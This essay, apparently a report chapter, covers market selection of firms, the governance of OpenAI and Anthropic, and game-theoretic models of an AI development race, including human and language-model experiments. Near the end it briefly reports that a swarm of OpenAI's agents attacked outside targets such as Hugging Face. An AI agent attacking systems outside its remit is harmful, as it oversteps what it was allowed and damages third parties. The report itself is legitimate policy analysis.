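Alvaro Sandroni's results from 2000 are more favorable to rational investors in general. In his model, investors also choose how much to save and can trade on every possible event. Their attitudes to risk then don't matter in the long run, and among equally patient investors, those who predict most accurately end up with almost all the wealth. For example, suppose two investors with logarithmic utility trade on a fair coin, and one knows it is fair while the other thinks it lands heads 60% of the time. The mistaken investor's wealth typically falls by about 2% per toss relative to the other's, so after 100 tosses the ratio is about an eighth of what it was.

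Patience can outweigh accuracy, though. If the mistaken investor gives the next round 98% as much weight as the current one, and the accurate investor gives it only 95%, the mistaken one wins by saving more. In 2006 Blume and Easley showed that markets can also fail to select for accurate beliefs when investors can't trade on every event.

Whether competition favours profit-maximising firms depends on how they are funded. Blume and Easley found in 2002 that it does if firms can grow only by reinvesting their own profits, but may not if firms grow by attracting outside investment. In a 1999 model by Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner, a firm that maximises the expected value of its dividends pays out everything above a certain reserve. Eventually a run of losses will be long enough to use up that reserve, so the firm is certain to fail, whereas one that keeps adding to its reserves may survive forever.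 After enough time, nearly all the surviving firms could be ones that didn't maximise profit.

AI developers depend heavily on outside investment. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reports that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand. A company with that much cash can survive many expensive mistakes. But Anthropic had also committed to buying roughly $800 billion of computing power, about six times its cash, and Mowshowitz expects it to need even more. Such a company survives largely on investors' confidence in its future. Investors' forecasts may be good, but there have been too few frontier developers, over too few years, for competition to have weeded out the bad forecasts.

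### How closely real firms follow the theory

Texas electricity firms are among the best-studied examples. Each hour, they submitted schedules stating how much power they would sell at each price. Hortaçsu and Puller (2008), in *Understanding strategic bidding in multi-unit auctions*, had data on both the firms' bids and their costs, so they could work out which schedule would have earned each firm the most. The firms with the most at stake bid close to that schedule. Hortaçsu and Puller estimated that Reliant, one of the largest sellers, captured 79% of the gains available from bidding well, while several other firms captured less than 10%. Smaller firms raised their prices too steeply as the quantity increased, so they sold too little. An earlier version of the paper, *Understanding Strategic Bidding in Restructured Electricity Markets*, considered the costs of adjusting output, bottlenecks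 in the grid and collusion, and found that none explained the smaller firms' steep bids. It also found that these firms improved over time.

The smaller firms may have had good reason not to bid better. Suppose a team of expert traders costs $1 million a year and raises profits by 2% of sales. Hiring the team makes sense for a firm with sales of $100 million, which would gain $2 million, but not for one with sales of $10 million, which would gain only $200,000. But Hortaçsu, Luco and colleagues (2019), in *Does Strategic Ability Affect Efficiency?*, estimated how many steps ahead each Texas firm reasoned about its competitors, and found that managers' education mattered as well as the size of the firm.

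Managers also seem to matter when firms choose which markets to enter. Goldfarb and Xiao (2011), in *Who thinks about the competition?*, studied new local telephone companies after a 1996 law opened the American market to competition. Suppose a city offers a total profit of 12 to share among the firms that enter, and a town offers 4. A manager who ignores competitors picks the city, but one who expects three other firms to enter the city picks the town, because a quarter of 12 is only 3. More experienced and better-educated managers tended to enter markets with fewer competitors. This pattern could have other causes, such as better-educated managers working for firms with different strengths. But the paper's estimates of managers' strategic ability also predicted later success. In an earlier version that used data from 2000, 2002 and 2004, firms with low estimates were more likely to leave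 the industry early, and average ability had risen substantially by 2004. This is some evidence for market selection, although it took years and many firms failed in the process.

Firms can also learn without failing. Ulrich Doraszelski, Gregory Lewis and Ariel Pakes studied the first six years of a British market in which power stations compete to help keep the frequency of the electricity supply steady. At first the firms knew little about demand or each other, and simple models of learning from past bids predicted their behaviour better than equilibrium models did. Prices later settled at a level consistent with equilibrium. Kasberger and Woodward (2025) say this took three to four years, and warn that equilibrium analysis doesn't suit auctions that are held rarely or soon after a major shock.

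Large, established firms may still miss out on profit. Stefano DellaVigna and Matthew Gentzkow examined prices at 73 American chains of supermarkets, drugstores and general retailers. Most chains charged nearly the same price for a product in all their stores, although customers in poorer areas were usually more sensitive to prices. DellaVigna and Gentzkow estimated that the median chain would earn $16 million more a year if it set the most profitable price in each store. Managers may keep prices uniform out of inertia or worry about the brand's image. If customers would resent paying different prices, the true loss is smaller than the estimate.

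Firms come closest to the theory when they make the same decision many times, soon see its effect on profits, and have enough at stake to employ specialists. An AI developer's decisions about what to charge for access to its models meet these conditions fairly well, but a decision about whether to stop training a powerful model does not. A developer may face that decision only a few times, its competitors may have little experience with it either, and the developer may never learn what would have happened if it had decided differently.

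### OpenAI's board and its chief executive

A decision like that also depends on who has the power to make it. On 17 November 2023, the board of the non-profit that controlled OpenAI dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, for not being "consistently candid" with it. OpenAI (2023) said the board's fundamental responsibility was to advance the company's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. The independent directors, who formed a majority, owned no shares in OpenAI. Someone who had read only the company's rules would have concluded that the board had the final say and put the mission before profit.

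Altman returned four days later. Microsoft, a major business partner, and most of the workforce had supported him, according to Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *OpenAI has 'full confidence' in CEO Sam Altman after investigation*. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) notes that most of the directors who had removed him then left the board.

The dispute is weak evidence that OpenAI chose profit over safety. The law firm WilmerHale later investigated, and OpenAI's summary of its findings attributes the dismissal to a loss of trust in Altman rather than concerns about safety or the pace of development. The dispute is much better evidence about who held power. WilmerHale found that the board was entitled to dismiss Altman and had not expected his dismissal to destabilise the company, but the directors couldn't use that right effectively when staff and investors opposed them. To predict the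 outcome, we would have needed to model the board, Altman, the employees and the investors as separate players.

In an October 2025 restructuring, OpenAI's business became a public benefit corporation, which must consider a stated public purpose as well as its shareholders' profits. OpenAI's *Our structure* explains that the non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints all the corporation's directors and can replace them at any time, although it held only 26% of the shares when the restructuring closed. Microsoft held about 27%, and employees and other investors held the rest. *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* (Bracy, 2026) points out that a special share would let the Foundation keep control of the board even if it sold its whole stake.

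Nearly the same people sit on both boards, which makes this look like control by a single body, but they have to apply different standards to different questions. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* reports that the corporation's directors may not consider shareholders' financial interests on safety and security matters. Suppose a month's delay would lose the company $1 billion and slightly reduce the risk of misuse. If the directors treat this as a safety question, they can't consider the $1 billion and should delay. If they treat it as a commercial question, they may launch. A single utility function over outcomes can't produce both decisions, so we would also need to know how the directors will classify the question.

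In practice, most such decisions don't start with the board. Stokel-Walker explains that under OpenAI's safety rules, the chief executive or a designated alternative decides whether a model is safe enough to release. A committee of the Foundation can halt a release even if the model meets the company's safety thresholds. So a release doesn't show whether the committee agreed with the chief executive or was merely reluctant to intervene. For ordinary releases, we could treat the company as one agent with the chief executive's preferences, but that would be riskier for a release the committee might want to stop.

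### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic, which sold shares to the public in November 2026, divides power differently. It is also a public benefit corporation. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes several classes of shares, which give different groups these powers:

| Group | Power |
|---|---|
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors |
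| The seven co-founders, through one shared share | 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the other directors |
| Public shareholders | The remaining 49.9% of those votes |
| Employees other than the founders | Votes on a few limited matters |

The trust is meant to have five trustees with no financial interest in the company, and it chooses four of the seven directors. But a board committee can reject the trust's choice for one of those four seats and put it to a vote of the employees, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese news report. Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

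The founders may not act as one agent either. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that if a majority of them can't agree on how to use their shared vote, it matches the public shareholders' vote. The public can therefore decide a matter only when the founders are divided. The founders' share disappears once the group that holds it has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. Anthropic's preferences could then change considerably, even if its technology and competitors stayed the same.

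One empty board seat may be enough to change who makes a company's decisions. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) described the board shortly before the share offering, when the trust had filled only three of its four seats, other shareholders had filled three, and the chief executive could break ties. If the directors had split along those lines, the chief executive's side would have won. With the fourth seat filled, the trust's directors would have won four to three.

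Anthropic's legal purpose doesn't settle what these people should choose. The company must balance its shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct affects, and the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Suppose the directors score two options on each:

| | Shareholders | People affected | Humanity's long-term benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | 10 | 2 | 2 |
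| Delay | 5 | 4 | 4 |

With equal weights, releasing now averages about 4.7 and delaying about 4.3. If shareholders get a weight of 20% and the other two get 40% each, releasing now scores 3.6 and delaying 4.2. Both sets of weights balance the three interests. ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) reports a similar point from experts who spoke to the Associated Press, who said the company has wide leeway to decide how to measure whether it is benefiting society.

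It is not clear that Anthropic's board would decide whether to release a dangerous model. Kevin Frazier, who directs a law and AI programme at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he didn't think he had seen any explicit requirement for the company to leave that decision to its directors. Anyone who assigns the company a single payoff for slowing down therefore has to decide whether that payoff belongs to the chief executive, the founders or the directors the trust has chosen, and what happens if they disagree.

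## What do models of an AI race assume about the companies in it?

People often describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma. For this to be true of two companies, each must rank the outcomes in this order, from best to worst:

1. It races and the other pauses.
2. Both pause.
3. Both race.
4. It pauses and the other races.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) presents the case for racing as a payoff table with this order, then rejects that case. The paper argues that racing sacrifices safety, that its benefits may be smaller than people think, and that it makes opponents more likely to race. The last point is a problem for the whole table, which assumes that a player can't influence the other side's choice.

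### Does a shared catastrophe change the game?

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, disputes the order of the first two outcomes, because a company whose AI might kill everyone may prefer a joint pause to racing alone. The essay assumes that whoever builds superintelligent AI first loses control of it with probability q. Suppose winning is worth 10, losing to a rival's safe AI is worth −10, doom is worth −90 and a joint pause is worth 0. If both companies race, each is equally likely to win.

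| Outcome for one company | q = 5% | q = 20% |
|---|---|---|
| It races and the other pauses | 5 | −10 |
| Both pause | 0 | 0 |
| Both race | −4.5 | −18 |
| It pauses and the other races | −14 | −26 |

The first column is a prisoner's dilemma. The second is a stag hunt, in which each player wants to do what the other does, so pausing together and racing together are both equilibria. The game changes when q reaches W/(W + D), where W is the value of winning and D is the size of the loss from doom. This threshold is 10% with these numbers. It would be 1% if doom were 99 times as bad as winning is good, and 50% if the loss and the gain were equally large.

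The essay is right that the switch doesn't depend on how bad it is to lose, but a company needs more assurance that the other will pause when losing is worse. In the second column, a company does better by pausing only if it thinks the other is at least 44% likely to pause. If losing were worth −30 instead of −10, that threshold would be 62%.

One commenter replied that winning might be at least as good for the winner as doom would be bad, since the winner could use vast resources for its own ends. An individual leader might also hope that superintelligent AI would save them from dying of old age. Either would raise the switching point. Another commenter proposed a game in which everyone dies if anybody builds the AI, so nobody can gain by building it. The author answered that this result follows from the essay's model only if doom is certain, but could hold more widely if the loser's AI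 were dangerous too.

The essay also assumes that the risk is the same whether one company races or both do. If a race made the companies careless, and the risk rose from 20% to more than 29% when both raced, each would do better to pause, whether or not the other did. So we need to know how competition affects the risk.

### Cutting safety to win

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents an early formal model of an AI race. In it, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ, and each team chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A working AI is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to each other team, and a disaster is worth 0 to every team, so e measures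 the enmity between teams.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If all choose the same safety level s, each wins with probability 1/n. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning is worth se more to it than losing, so its expected gain is seε/μ. But with probability 1/n it would have won anyway, and in that case it has added ε to its risk of disaster, so its expected loss is ε/n. The gain and loss are equal when s = μ/(en), which is the equilibrium safety level, capped at 1.

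The table shows the probability of disaster when μ is 2 and e is 1, so that a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

In this model, the race is more dangerous when teams know their own and each other's capabilities. A team that knows it is weak cuts safety to make up for it, and a leader that knows a rival is close behind cuts safety to stay ahead. Less enmity between teams lowers the risk. When enmity (e) is 0.5, two teams that know each other's capabilities cause a disaster 23% of the time instead of 42%. Adding teams usually raises the risk, but it can lower it when capability matters a lot and each team knows only its own. In that case only weak teams take risks, and having more teams makes a weak winner less likely.

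Each team chooses its safety level once and can't respond to what the others choose. A team therefore can't persuade a rival to be cautious by being cautious itself, and it can use what it learns about rivals only to compete. Real companies make many decisions over several years and can react to each other, so learning more about rivals could instead make them more cautious.

### Racing and pacing

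Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, model two companies that can change speed at any time. Like the other models here, theirs treats each company as a single agent, which is a doubtful assumption for decisions of this kind, as we have seen. It works as follows:

- Capabilities: each company chooses a development speed from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing), and its capability is the sum of its past development.
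- Safety threshold: safety research can handle AI up to a certain capability, which grows at a constant speed g, slower than a company can race.
- Disaster risk: there is no risk while the more capable company is at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster may strike at any time and end both companies' profits for good.
- Profits: a company with capability A and a rival with capability B earns profits in proportion to exp(αA − βB). Its own progress raises its profits and its rival's progress lowers them.

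Companies are pacing when they advance exactly as fast as the safety threshold. To compare pacing with racing, let α be 0.5, β 0.3 and g 0.5, and let the companies discount future profits at a rate r of 0.3 a year. If only one company races for a year, its profits grow by about 65% and its rival's fall by about 26%. If both race, each company's profits grow by 22% a year. Suppose the hazard λ, the rate at which disasters occur, is the same at any distance above the threshold. A hazard of 0.2 means an 18% chance of disaster within a year.

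If both companies start level with the threshold, the value of each strategy to each company, in years of current profit, is

pacing: 1 / (r − g(α − β)) = 1 / (0.3 − 0.1) = 5,

racing: 1 / (r − (α − β) + λ) = 1 / (0.1 + λ).

| Hazard | Both pace | Both race | Chance of disaster within ten years of racing | Which strategy is an equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5 | 6.67 | 39% | Racing |
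| 0.1 | 5 | 5 | 63% | Both |
| 0.2 | 5 | 3.33 | 86% | Both |
| 0.3 | 5 | 2.5 | 95% | Pacing |

At a hazard of 0.05, the companies prefer to race even though a disaster is certain if they never stop. They care little about profits far in the future, and a disaster costs them only profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that companies that also cared about harm to society would pace more readily.

If the hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), which is 0.1 here, pacing can't last. Either company can guarantee itself at least the racing payoff by racing, whatever the other does, so neither will accept a payoff of 5. This doesn't rule out every more complicated arrangement. Fudenberg and Koh's proof that the companies must race in every equilibrium also requires the discount rate and hazard to add up to more than 1.7 with these profit figures, and here they add up to 0.35.

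### When does racing stop being an equilibrium?

At a hazard of 0.2, pacing is worth 5 and racing only 3.33, so two companies that could decide together would pace. But a single company chooses only its own speed. If its rival is level with it and will race regardless, slowing down would lower its profits without reducing the danger, because the risk depends on the more capable company.

Only a company that is ahead can reduce the risk by itself. If the leader is at the safety threshold and its rival is behind and racing, the leader stays safe by pacing, but the rival gains on it. Until the rival catches up, pacing is as good for the leader as a plan worth 1/(r + β − gα) = 1/0.35, or 2.86 years of current profit. Racing preserves the lead and is worth 1/(0.1 + λ), where λ is the hazard, so it is the better choice if the hazard is below 0.25. Compared with racing throughout, pacing for a year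 and then going back to racing would lose the leader 0.14 years of current profit at a hazard of 0.2 and gain it 0.11 at a hazard of 0.3.

This gives the separate condition for racing, which is that the hazard is at most (1 − g)α, or 0.25. Fudenberg and Koh require a strategy to be a best response from every position the companies could be in, including positions the strategy would never lead to. If the hazard is above 0.25, "always race" fails this requirement because a leader at the threshold would rather slow down.

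When the hazard is between 0.1 and 0.25, racing and pacing are both equilibria. Which one the companies reach depends on what each expects the other to do, so it can't be predicted even from exact knowledge of the hazard and the profits. At a hazard of 0.15, Fudenberg and Koh's results imply another equilibrium, in which the companies take turns at risky development and both earn more than they would by pacing. Successful cooperation between companies can therefore be more dangerous for everyone else.

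Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.75, the two cutoffs fall to 0.05 and 0.125, so at a hazard of 0.2 pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not. But pacing also has to start early enough. Suppose the hazard is 0.2, g is 0.5, and the companies are level but already above the threshold, where existing systems stay dangerous even during a pause. They will wait for safety research to catch up only if that takes less than about 1.6 years. If it would take longer, they race even under the pacing strategy.

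The model also assumes that both companies know the hazard. If one believed it was 0.05 and the other 0.2, the first would expect a payoff of at least 6.67 from racing and would stop pacing, although its rival would still have good reason to continue. This assumption seems to me a major obstacle to applying the result, since nobody has measured the hazard and companies disagree about how dangerous AI is.

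### When rivals can hide their progress

Companies usually have more capable systems in-house than they have released. Fudenberg and Koh model this with a fixed lag between developing a system and releasing it. During the lag, the rival can't see the system, and the system creates neither profit nor risk. The companies pace themselves until one discovers that the other has raced, and then both race. A longer lag lets the company that raced first build a bigger lead before its rival responds.

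At a hazard of 0.2, pacing remains an equilibrium if the lag is at most 4.6 years. At 0.12, where pacing is only slightly better than racing, the lag can be at most about eight months. Pacing is an equilibrium regardless of the lag if the hazard is above 0.25, but it is never one if the hazard is below 0.1. Outside evaluators who report on unreleased systems could shorten the lag, which matters most when the hazard is barely high enough for pacing.

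Information has the opposite effect in Armstrong and colleagues' model because the teams learn how strong their rivals are before they make their only choice, while Fudenberg and Koh's companies learn what their rivals have done and can still respond. A policy of openness could give companies both kinds of information, so we can't tell from either model alone whether it would make a race safer.

### Stopping for good

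Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, said in January 2026 that he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew all his competitors would pause too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. These remarks fit a stag hunt, though they don't rule out a prisoner's dilemma, where players would also welcome a pause that bound everyone. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) start from the same remarks and ask why companies that want to stop together might fail to.

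In this model, a company that stops can't restart, perhaps because rebuilding its teams and infrastructure would be too hard. The risk comes from development and ends when both companies have stopped. Suppose the hazard rises as AI advances, and profits respond to progress as before. When both companies advance, each one's profits grow at a rate of only 0.2, so if they could agree to stop together, they would stop when the hazard reached 0.2. But a company whose rival has already stopped gains at a rate of 0.5 by continuing, so it doesn't stop until the hazard reaches 0.5.

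If the companies see each other stop immediately, and it is common knowledge that both are rational, they stop at 0.5 in every equilibrium. They go no further because either can stop there, knowing that the other will see it and stop too. They don't stop sooner because the first to stop couldn't restart when its rival pulled ahead. In the pacing model, the threat of a renewed race makes companies hold back. Here stopping is irreversible, which removes that threat, though the models also differ in other ways.

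Now suppose the hazard is constant at 0.6, high enough that both companies would stop at once under perfect visibility. Stopping together is worth 3.33 years of current profit, and racing forever is worth 1.43. If a company takes more than about 2.7 years on average to notice that its rival has stopped, racing forever becomes an equilibrium, because the first to stop would fall too far behind before the other noticed. If companies notice sooner than that, both eventually stop in every equilibrium, but each would prefer the other to stop first.

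### Doubts about the rival

Fudenberg and Koh then let each company suspect that its rival is irrational and will never stop. Unlike the suspicion that a rival is committed to tit-for-tat, this makes cooperation harder, because a rival that never stops won't reciprocate cooperation.

Suppose each company thinks there is a 60% chance that its rival is rational. With a hazard of 0.6 and the other numbers as before, their formulas give these expected payoffs:

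| Average time to notice a stop | Stop now, if a rational rival does too | Race until the rival has visibly stopped | Stop first, hoping a rational rival follows | Both race forever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 years | 2.33 | 2.32 | 1.21 | 1.43 |
| 2 years | 2.33 | 2.35 | 1.27 | 1.43 |
| 1 year | 2.33 | 2.43 | 1.52 | 1.43 |

The second and third columns assume that a rational rival stops now, and the fourth that it stops once it notices.

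- At 2.5 years, stopping together beats waiting for proof, so it is an equilibrium. Racing forever is one too, because nobody gains by stopping first.
- At two years, waiting for proof is better than stopping. Each company waits for the other, and both race forever in every equilibrium.
- At one year, stopping first is better than racing forever. The probability that two rational companies race forever is then at most 54%.

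Faster detection can therefore make things worse before it makes them better. This matters even if the companies have no serious doubts about each other's rationality, though more trust helps. If each were 95% sure that the other was rational, and took two years on average to notice that the other had stopped, the probability that two rational companies would race forever would be at most 5%.

However, the result for two years depends on companies choosing their exact best responses. Waiting is worth only 0.7% more than stopping, so companies willing to give up 1% of their payoff could still stop together. We should take the general lesson about detection and trust more seriously than the precise boundaries.

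### Racing at a loss

In the pacing model, safety research advances at the same speed however companies spend their money. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) instead assumes that companies divide limited resources between speed and safety. It finds that when the same total resources are split among more companies, they spend a larger share on speed, and AGI is more likely to end in disaster. It also finds that when the market is larger than a certain size, companies race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good.

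A simple example shows how this can be rational. Suppose safe AGI is worth 10 to the winner and nothing to the others, while a disaster costs every company 50 and has a probability of 30%. AGI then has a negative expected value even for the winner, 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 50 = −8. But if four companies will build it anyway, a fifth that stays out still faces the risk of disaster and expects −0.3 × 50 = −15. If it joins and has an equal chance of winning, it expects 0.2 × 0.7 × 10 − 15 = −13.6, so it joins. This assumes that joining leaves the risk at about 30%. If joining raised it above about 33%, the fifth company would do better to stay out.

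*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about what it calls the "suicide region", where companies invest and deploy as fast as possible despite expected losses. It rejects the idea that the threat of a large enough shared catastrophe will make competitors hold back. This is partly compatible with the stag hunt argument, since racing is also an equilibrium of a stag hunt. The two disagree about whether racing is the only equilibrium, which depends largely on whether a company that holds back can get its rivals to do the same.

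Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model leaves some room for that. UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of them work, explains that if one company can credibly commit to moving more cautiously, its competitors should slow down in response. It also reports that limits on resources such as computing power can backfire. When there are few competitors, giving each one more resources may make AGI safer, because the companies spend some of them on safety, but when there are many, it can make AGI less safe.

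### Releasing a product too early

*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models product releases instead of a race to a single breakthrough. Two companies each decide whether to release an AI product now or test it privately and wait. A product released now may turn out to be unsafe, and the company can then withdraw it after paying for the harm it is liable for. A company that releases first keeps more than half of the market if its rival arrives later.

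Suppose private tests are perfectly accurate and each product has a 20% chance of being unsafe. A safe product earns 1 per period with the market to itself, and an unsafe one costs its maker 4.7. A company that releases early and alone then has an expected first-period payoff of 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 4.7 = −0.14. But suppose the first company to release keeps 70% of the market later, instead of the 50% it would get if both waited. If the two products are so similar in design that either both are safe or neither is, this advantage is worth 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, which exceeds the expected loss of 0.14. Releasing early is therefore profitable, and it is also the better choice if the rival releases early. So both release early, neither gets the advantage, and each ends up 0.07 worse off than if both had waited.

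This race is a prisoner's dilemma. Each company pays only for the harm its own product causes, and its rival's failure doesn't hurt it. If the products' risks were independent, both would be safe only 64% of the time, and the advantage would be worth 0.128. A company that released early alone would lose 0.14, which is more than the advantage is worth. If its rival also released early, the two would share the market and each would lose only 0.07, which is less. With independent risks, the game would therefore be a stag hunt, and Choi and colleagues attribute an early release in such cases to "fear of missing out".

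Companies may also wait too long to release a product. When private tests are unreliable and the products are very similar, each company can learn whether its own is safe by watching what happens to its rival's. Both may then hold back, even when they would earn more in total by releasing early. Being able to withdraw a product limits the losses from releasing it early to learn whether it is safe. This reasoning doesn't apply to a disaster that nobody could reverse.

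### How the conclusions depend on the assumptions

Each row of the table changes one assumption, using the numbers from the examples above. The models differ, so effect sizes can't be compared between rows.

| Assumption | Change | Effect | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of firms | Five teams instead of two, none of which knows anyone's capability | The probability of disaster rises from 0% to 60% | Armstrong and colleagues |
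| Motive | Companies also care about harm to society | They pace at lower hazards | *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* |
| Visibility of actions | Progress stays hidden for more than 4.6 years, at a hazard of 0.2 | Pacing stops being an equilibrium | *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* |
| Visibility of capabilities | Two teams learn how capable both of them are | The probability of disaster rises from 0% to 42% | Armstrong and colleagues |
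| Reversibility | A company that stops can't restart | Companies continue until the hazard reaches 0.5, though both would gain by stopping together at 0.2 | *Racing to Ruin* |
| Shared risk | Each company pays only for harm from its own product | The race can be a prisoner's dilemma | Choi and colleagues |
| Common knowledge of rationality | Each company sees a 40% chance that its rival will never stop, and takes two years on average to notice a stop | Both race forever in every equilibrium, instead of stopping eventually | *Racing to Ruin* |

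## Do AI developers behave as the race models predict?

Researchers can give people or language models the payoffs of an AI race and observe what they do. They can also study the recorded statements and decisions of real AI companies, but they can't control the conditions under which those companies act.

### A race game with people

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired people online and had each play a company developing a technology. In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time. Safe moved a player forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. Each round also paid points:

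| | Rival plays Safe | Rival plays Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Player plays Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Player plays Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

A race lasted at least five rounds, and after the fifth and each later round it had a 20% chance of ending. The player who had moved furthest won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize. Only players who won or tied could suffer a setback, in which they lost all their points from the race. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

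This maximum greatly affects the expected score of a player who always chooses Unsafe. Against a rival who always plays Safe, such a player expects about 109 points from a nine-round race when the maximum is 10%, 49 when it is 60%, and 12 when it is 90%. If both always play Safe, each gets 59. However, a single Unsafe move in nine rounds can raise a player's expected score at any of these levels, because it is enough to beat a rival who always plays Safe. Even with a maximum of 90%, that move carries only a 10% risk, and the player expects 99 points.

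Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered the prediction that people would play Unsafe less often with a maximum of 90% than with 60%. They found no difference, with both groups playing Unsafe about 56% of the time after the first round. People's attitudes to risk, measured by a choice between gambles, didn't predict their play either.

The researchers added the 10% group later, and its members played Unsafe 64% of the time. But 69% of them came from South Africa, compared with 23% of the 60% group. The difference in how often the groups played Unsafe was not statistically significant in regressions that controlled for nationality and other personal characteristics.

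Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns. In their fullest regressions, when a player had just played Safe and the race was about level, the odds that the player chose Unsafe were 1.8 to 1.9 times as high if the rival had just done so. In the kind of analysis they had registered in advance, which allows some pairs to be more reckless than others throughout, the odds were only 1.3 times as high, and the result narrowly missed statistical significance.

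The evidence that falling behind makes people act less safely is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players in a pair had just played Safe, those who were further behind chose Unsafe more often, but this was significant in only one of the two fullest regressions (p = 0.048 and p = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimated effect was small and in the opposite direction.

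### The evolutionary model's prediction

Fernández Domingos and Han also built a model of how strategies spread through a population. It contains four strategies: always Safe, always Unsafe, and two that copy the rival's last move, one starting with Safe and the other with Unsafe. Players compare payoffs and tend to switch to strategies that earn more. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, report what the model predicts when players nearly always switch to the better strategy:

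| Maximum risk of a setback | Unsafe play in the model | Unsafe play by people |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99.2% | 64% |
| 60% | 98.0% | 56% |
| 90% | 1.9% | 56% |

The model predicts that Unsafe play collapses between 60% and 90%, but people's behaviour didn't change at all over that range. Fernández Domingos and Han got a much better fit by making the model noisier. In the version that fits best, a player who compares their strategy with one that earns 50 points more switches only 62% of the time, and players also often pick a strategy at random. This noise pushes the four strategies towards being equally common, and if they were, exactly half of all moves would be Unsafe. A model this noisy will therefore predict rates fairly close to the human ones almost regardless of the payoffs, so its fit is weak evidence for the theory behind it.

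### Language models in the same game

Pham and colleagues gave the game to language models in August 2026. They first tested whether one small model, Qwen 2.5 (7B), could follow it. The model recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time and always found the right payoff for a single round. But it was right only 37% of the time when working out the current state of the race from its history, 22% when updating the state after a move, and 17% when calculating expected payoffs. A model like this can give a valid answer every round even if it can't reliably work out whether it is ahead.

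The researchers didn't run these checks on the seven newer models whose play they compared with people's. Over the first five rounds, the models' rates of Unsafe play ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. GPT-5.4-nano, at 54%, came closest to the human rate of 56%, but it chose its moves differently from people. In a statistical model that predicted the next move, the rival's last move accounted for 48% of the predictive weight for people and only 7% for GPT-5.4-nano.

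Claude Opus 5 played Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was 10% and almost never when it was 90%. It played Unsafe 33% of the time overall, which suggests that it mostly played Safe at 60% too. Playing Unsafe only at 10% is the best pattern for two players who are certain to act alike. If both always play Unsafe, each expects 61 points at 10% and 27 at 60%, compared with 59 if both always play Safe. The model was playing a copy of itself, so it may have expected the copy to make the same choices. It may also have considered a 10% risk acceptable.

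A sentence in the prompt could affect the models' choices more than anything in the game. When Pham and colleagues described the company's executive as very willing to take risks instead of very cautious, Unsafe play rose by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model.

We can't infer from either experiment how often an AI company will cut corners. The human players were individuals competing for a £2 prize, while a company's decisions come from directors, managers and investors with different aims. The players couldn't talk to each other or inspect each other's work, and a setback hurt only the player who suffered it, unlike a catastrophe that harms everyone. The human results do make it plausible that decision-makers respond more to a rival's behaviour than to the size of the risk. The results for language models would apply to companies mainly if they let such models make these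 decisions, and those decisions would then depend heavily on who wrote the prompt.

### What companies and their staff have said

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. It says that each company is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms".

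This request would make sense in either a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt, and employees might sign out of worry alone, whatever game their companies were in. The common knowledge that Schulman describes is also limited. After the statement, everyone knew that many employees wanted the option to slow down, but the statement didn't show what any company would do if its rivals slowed down first.

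In September, Amodei went further. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) argued that companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that safety work can keep up. His reasons were that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, because it was helping to build its successors, and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside targets, including the AI platform Hugging Face. He proposed three steps: outside evaluators embedded in each company, coordination between companies in democratic countries, and coordination between governments worldwide. Anthropic committed to only the first step on its own.

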